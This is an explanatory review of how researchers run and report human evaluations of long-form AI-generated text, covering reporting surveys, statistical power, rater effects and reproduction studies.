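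Drop-out can reverse a comparison. Suppose 100 people start a story with each of two models. With model A, 60 finish and give it an average of 4.2, while the 40 who quit would have given it 2.0. With model B, 90 finish and give it 3.9, and the ten who quit would also have given it 2.0. The averages for everyone who started are:

A = (60 × 4.2 + 40 × 2.0) / 100 = 3.32

B = (90 × 3.9 + 10 × 2.0) / 100 = 3.71

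A survey at the end would show A ahead by 0.3 points, although people's experience was better with B by almost 0.4 points. Researchers rarely know how the people who left would have answered, but they can report how many left and at which turn. They can also ask a random sample of players for an early rating, before most of the unhappy ones leave.

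## Papers from 2023 to 2025: what researchers report about their raters

We know about several weaknesses in the studies discussed so far only because the researchers published the details. Yang and colleagues printed the instruction that told crowd workers to skim two long stories, and Akoury and colleagues reported both pay and actual working times. Most researchers disclose much less. Mei and colleagues measured disclosure by checking conference papers against 20 reporting criteria.

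### From 9,172 papers to 284

Mei and colleagues started with 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025, which a keyword search narrowed to 8,408. They then used votes from three language models to identify 3,620 papers on long-form generation, 1,891 of them with human evaluation. They read 356 of the 1,891 in full, all from 2024 and 2025, and found that 72, about a fifth, didn't qualify. The true number with human evaluation is therefore probably a few hundred below 1,891.

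Five people read the remaining 284 papers, with one reader for most of them, and recorded what each paper disclosed about the first human evaluation it described. These are 15 of the 20 criteria:

| What the researchers reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Qualities the raters judged | 98% |
| Number of texts judged | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Anything about the raters' background | 71% |
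| A reason for choosing those qualities | 52% |
| Guidelines given to raters | 52% |
| Inter-rater agreement | 46% |
| Where they recruited the raters | 35% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Steps to ensure careful rating | 22% |
| Limitations of the evaluation | 18% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
| Standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval | 9.6% |
| Removal of unreliable ratings | 6% |
| A power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

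The median paper met 7 of the 20 criteria. Five papers met more than 13, although Mei and colleagues think most studies should be able to report 15 or 16. Researchers typically report, for example, that three people scored some stories for coherence, but often don't report how they defined coherence for the raters or whether they paid them enough to read each story in full.

The readers gave credit for any mention of a detail, however vague, so the documentation is poorer than these percentages suggest. But a "no" could also mean that the researchers hadn't taken a step, or that the question didn't apply. Researchers who rate the texts themselves have no recruitment website or pay to report, and a study with one rater has no inter-rater agreement. The statistics criterion covers only the three measures in the table, so a paper that reports only a significance test would apparently not meet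 it. Seven out of 20 is therefore too low a score for most of these papers.

Agreement among the readers was moderate. Mei and colleagues tested it on only five papers, and they report two different sets of figures. Their description of the method gives 81% agreement on yes/no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. Later, a sample paragraph meant to show how briefly researchers can report such details gives 73% and 0.54.

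Errors of this size would affect the low percentages most. Suppose readers misjudge 10% of the papers that report a detail and 10% of those that don't. If half of all papers report it, the mistakes cancel out and the survey result is still 50%. If only 5% report it, the result is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14%. Rarely reported details may therefore be even rarer than the table shows.

The reported rates also have sampling error. For a rate near 50%, the standard error with 284 papers is about 3 percentage points, which matches the range the researchers give beside their main chart. A table in their appendix lists 0.13 points, which is the correct figure divided by the square root of 500, the number of times the computer resampled the papers. This smaller number measures the precision of the simulation, and it would shrink with more resampling even if no papers were added.

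### Comparison with earlier papers

Before their experiments with crowd workers and teachers, Karpinska and colleagues surveyed what 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 reported about their raters. Of these papers, 32 omitted the workers' qualifications, 35 omitted their pay, and 14 omitted the number of raters. So 22% reported pay, compared with 29% in the later survey. With only 45 papers in the earlier group, that difference is about one standard error.

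The samples also differ too much to compare directly. All 45 earlier papers used Mechanical Turk, where every rater expects payment, and 28 of them had workers rate single sentences. The later papers cover longer text and every kind of rater, including colleagues who may have been unpaid. Mei and colleagues counted requirements for raters only when they knew where the raters came from, so the apparent drop in papers reporting any, from 29% of the earlier papers to 14% of the later ones, may not be real. Among the papers that named a source, about 40% gave requirements.

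A single survey covering the whole period is better evidence of change. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. They scored each task only on the details that applied to it, so they did not penalise a study with one rater for not reporting kappa. On 72 tasks that people had also coded, the model matched the agreed answers about as well as two people matched each other (alpha of 0.61 against 0.59).

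Reporting improved faster from 2018 to 2021 than it did afterwards. In 2022 the conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and raters, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate gain from it. They suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading. Throughout the period, researchers described their raters less fully when the raters were judging a model's output than when they were building a dataset, even though those judgements often support a paper's main claim.

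The percentages in the two surveys are hard to interpret without knowing what each one counted. Kunilovskaya and colleagues, whose survey was broader, found information on recruitment for 90% of tasks, while Mei and colleagues found a recruitment source in 35% of papers. The first survey probably counted general descriptions such as "crowd workers", and the second required the platform to be named. For guidelines, the first survey's figure was lower, at 34% against 52% in the second, which accepted a description of the instructions.

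### A smaller share of a larger field

The counts from the filtering stage also show how often researchers who study long-form generation ask people to judge it:

| Year | Long-form papers | With human evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% |
| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% |

Mei and colleagues describe this as a decline, although the share rose in 2024 before it fell. Papers with human evaluation almost doubled in number over the two years and went from 19% to 22% of all conference papers. The share of long-form papers with human evaluation fell in 2025 because the number of long-form papers grew by 1,147, while the number with human evaluation grew by only 299. All these counts rely on the models' sorting, which may have drifted as the subjects of the papers changed.

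Model judges probably explain part of the gap, since half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read used one. They also report growing use of human ratings to validate such judges, counting any paper in which people and a model scored the same qualities. The share of such papers at the conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024 but fell to 12% in 2025. GPT-4o-mini labelled the papers, and in a test it answered this question correctly for only 76% of papers, so labelling errors could easily account for the difference between 4% and 12%.

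### How many judgements are enough

No paper in the sample used a power analysis. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Suppose readers prefer system B to system A in 60% of pairwise comparisons. The number of independent judgements needed to detect this with 80% power, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, is:

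n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Smaller preferences take far more judgements to detect, with 783 needed for a 55% preference and 47 for a 70% preference.

The median study in the survey used 170 texts. That may be an improvement on the median of 100 in an earlier survey cited by *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), although the two surveys covered different kinds of paper. If one person judges each of 170 pairs, the power to detect a 60% preference is about 75%, slightly below the target. Having three people judge every pair gives 510 judgements, which looks like plenty.

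However, those 510 judgements are not independent, because one rater's taste affects all of that rater's choices, as in the ELI5 study. Suppose readers choose B 60% of the time on average, but their individual rates vary with a standard deviation of 11 points, so that one reader picks B half of the time and another 71%. Two choices by the same reader then have a correlation of 0.11² / (0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.05. The usual correction divides the number of judgements by 1 plus this correlation times the number of other judgements each rater makes:

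effective number = 510 / (1 + 169 × 0.05) ≈ 54

If the same three people judged 1,000 pairs each, the effective number would rise only to 59. Thirty people judging 17 pairs each would give 283 from the same 510 judgements. The usual design, with a few raters and many texts, is therefore a poor way to learn what readers in general prefer. This is less of a problem when raters check facts, because their verdicts should depend less on taste. The correction also leaves out the overlap between votes on the same pair, which arises because a pair with an obvious winner will get three matching votes.

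Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, took both kinds of overlap into account for Likert ratings. They estimated how much texts and raters vary from several large collections of ratings, then simulated thousands of studies and counted how many detected the difference they had built in. The most common design at EMNLP in 2019 had three workers and 100 texts. With typical variation, it had enough power only if the systems differed by at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The teachers who rated WritingPrompts stories scored the human ones only 0.65 points higher than GPT-2's for coherence, and few new models improve on the previous one by that much.

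Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. With 25 independent judgements, B needs at least 18 votes, or 72%, for a significant result. If the true preference is 60%, about 15% of such studies will reach that number, and all of those will overstate the preference by at least 12 points. When researchers publish mainly their significant results, readers see mostly these overestimates. Card and colleagues advise against using a study's own result to calculate its power afterwards, because that result may be an overestimate. It is better to calculate power before the study, using a range of plausible differences.

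### Repeating an evaluation

ReproNLP, a series of joint exercises, has had research groups repeat published human evaluations, which is the most direct way to test them. Braun (2025), in *ReproHum #0031-01*, repeated part of a 2022 study by Yao and colleagues, who had built a system that writes questions and answers about children's storybooks. In the original study, five people rated the readability of question-answer pairs from this system, an older system and human writers on a scale from 1 to 5.

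The published paper said only that there were "five human participants". The organisers of the exercise wrote to Yao and colleagues and learned that two were specialists in education and three in language processing. They also obtained the original spreadsheet, which defined readability differently from the paper. Nobody could find the instructions, so Braun wrote new ones, and all five of the new raters were specialists in language processing. An earlier reproduction by another group had used undergraduates. The average scores were:

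| Source of the questions and answers | Original | Undergraduates | Braun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.95 | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| New system | 4.71 | 4.52 | 3.85 |
| Older system | 4.08 | 4.17 | 3.14 |

All three groups ranked the sources in the same order. In Braun's study the new system scored 0.71 points higher than the older one, close to the original gap of 0.63. But every score was lower than in the original study, by up to 0.94 points. Researchers therefore can't compare scores from different groups directly, a problem that also arose with the two groups of teachers in the WritingPrompts study. Braun suggests that raters in 2024, who had used ChatGPT, may have expected more of generated text. The vague scale and the different mix of raters could also explain the drop.

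Yao and colleagues had reported a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.73 and 0.79, which is above the conventional minimum for agreement between raters. Braun obtained 0.41. Neither reproduction team could get the published values from the original ratings, and the group with undergraduates calculated 0.43 from them. The 2022 paper would still earn the point that Mei and colleagues' list gives for reporting agreement.

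The texts in this study were single questions with short answers, which are much easier to judge than a report or a story. The reproduction also depended on researchers who had kept their files and were willing to share them. Braun thinks a design based only on the published paper would have been significantly different and might well have given different results.

### A form to fill in

Shimorina and Belz proposed a standard form for reporting these details in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021). It asked for a power calculation and a link to the code used for it. The 284 papers that contained no power calculation all appeared at least three years later. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) describes the current form, which has five sections on the study's documents, the systems, the texts and raters, the qualities judged, and ethics.

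An older version of the form had one question about the kind of rater. The new form has separate questions about whether the raters are specialists in the subject, whether they were paid, whether the researchers already knew them and whether any were the researchers themselves. It also has separate questions about agreement between raters and about each rater's consistency with their own earlier answers, which Amidei and colleagues recommended checking. Researchers fill in the section on qualities once for each quality they measure. They enter both the name the raters saw and a standard name, because two studies of "readability" may not have measured the same thing. A completed form would have preserved the definition in the storybook study's spreadsheet.

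Belz and Thomson want researchers to complete the form before the study begins and submit it as part of a public plan. Readers could then see whether the number of raters changed later. Shimorina and Belz (2022) called the work of filling in an earlier version substantial. Belz and Thomson agree that the form is a burden, especially the first time, but find that it becomes much lighter with practice. Mei and colleagues ask only for a paragraph that covers most of their criteria. That is more realistic for a small study, but a paragraph leaves little room for the exact wording of the questions, which researchers would need to repeat the study.

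### When a well-described study fails

Reporting everything on these lists doesn't make a study's design valid. A researcher could disclose the pay, the guidelines and the number of raters in a study where none of the raters read the stories. Karpinska and colleagues described their crowd task in detail and ran it on three days with the same settings, and on one of those days the workers agreed with each other no more than they would have by chance.

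*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader test, with eight reproductions of six experiments, including Braun's. The organisers gave every team far more detail than the published papers contained. For three experiments, every reproduction ranked the systems as the original had. For another, two teams disagreed about which of two summarisation systems was better.

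The other two reproductions failed more clearly. In the first, two raters checked definitions of scientific terms for factual errors and could use the internet. In the original experiment, both raters found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from three systems. In the reproduction, both new raters found errors in 57%, 51% and 54%, so the systems barely differed. In the second, raters judged how well rewritten sentences kept their meaning. The system with the highest score in the original (90 out of 100) came last in the reproduction (46).

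Belz and colleagues had language models repeat the check of the definitions, and the models ranked the three systems in the same order as the original raters. The researchers take this as a sign that the original result is nearer the truth and that the new raters may have been unusual. This is reasonable evidence, but settling such disputes this way is risky because researchers also use human ratings to decide whether to trust a model judge.

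In the exercises from 2023 to 2025, scores were usually more stable in studies with at least seven raters. They were also somewhat more stable when raters compared texts instead of rating them directly, and less stable when the task was difficult. The organisers didn't vary these features one at a time. The check of the definitions had only two raters and a hard task, so it's unclear which caused the failure.

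Reporting the number of raters is useful even when a study had only two. Readers can then treat the result as tentative before anyone repeats the study, and a team repeating it knows to hire more raters. Of the papers that Mei and colleagues read, 23% did not give the number of raters.
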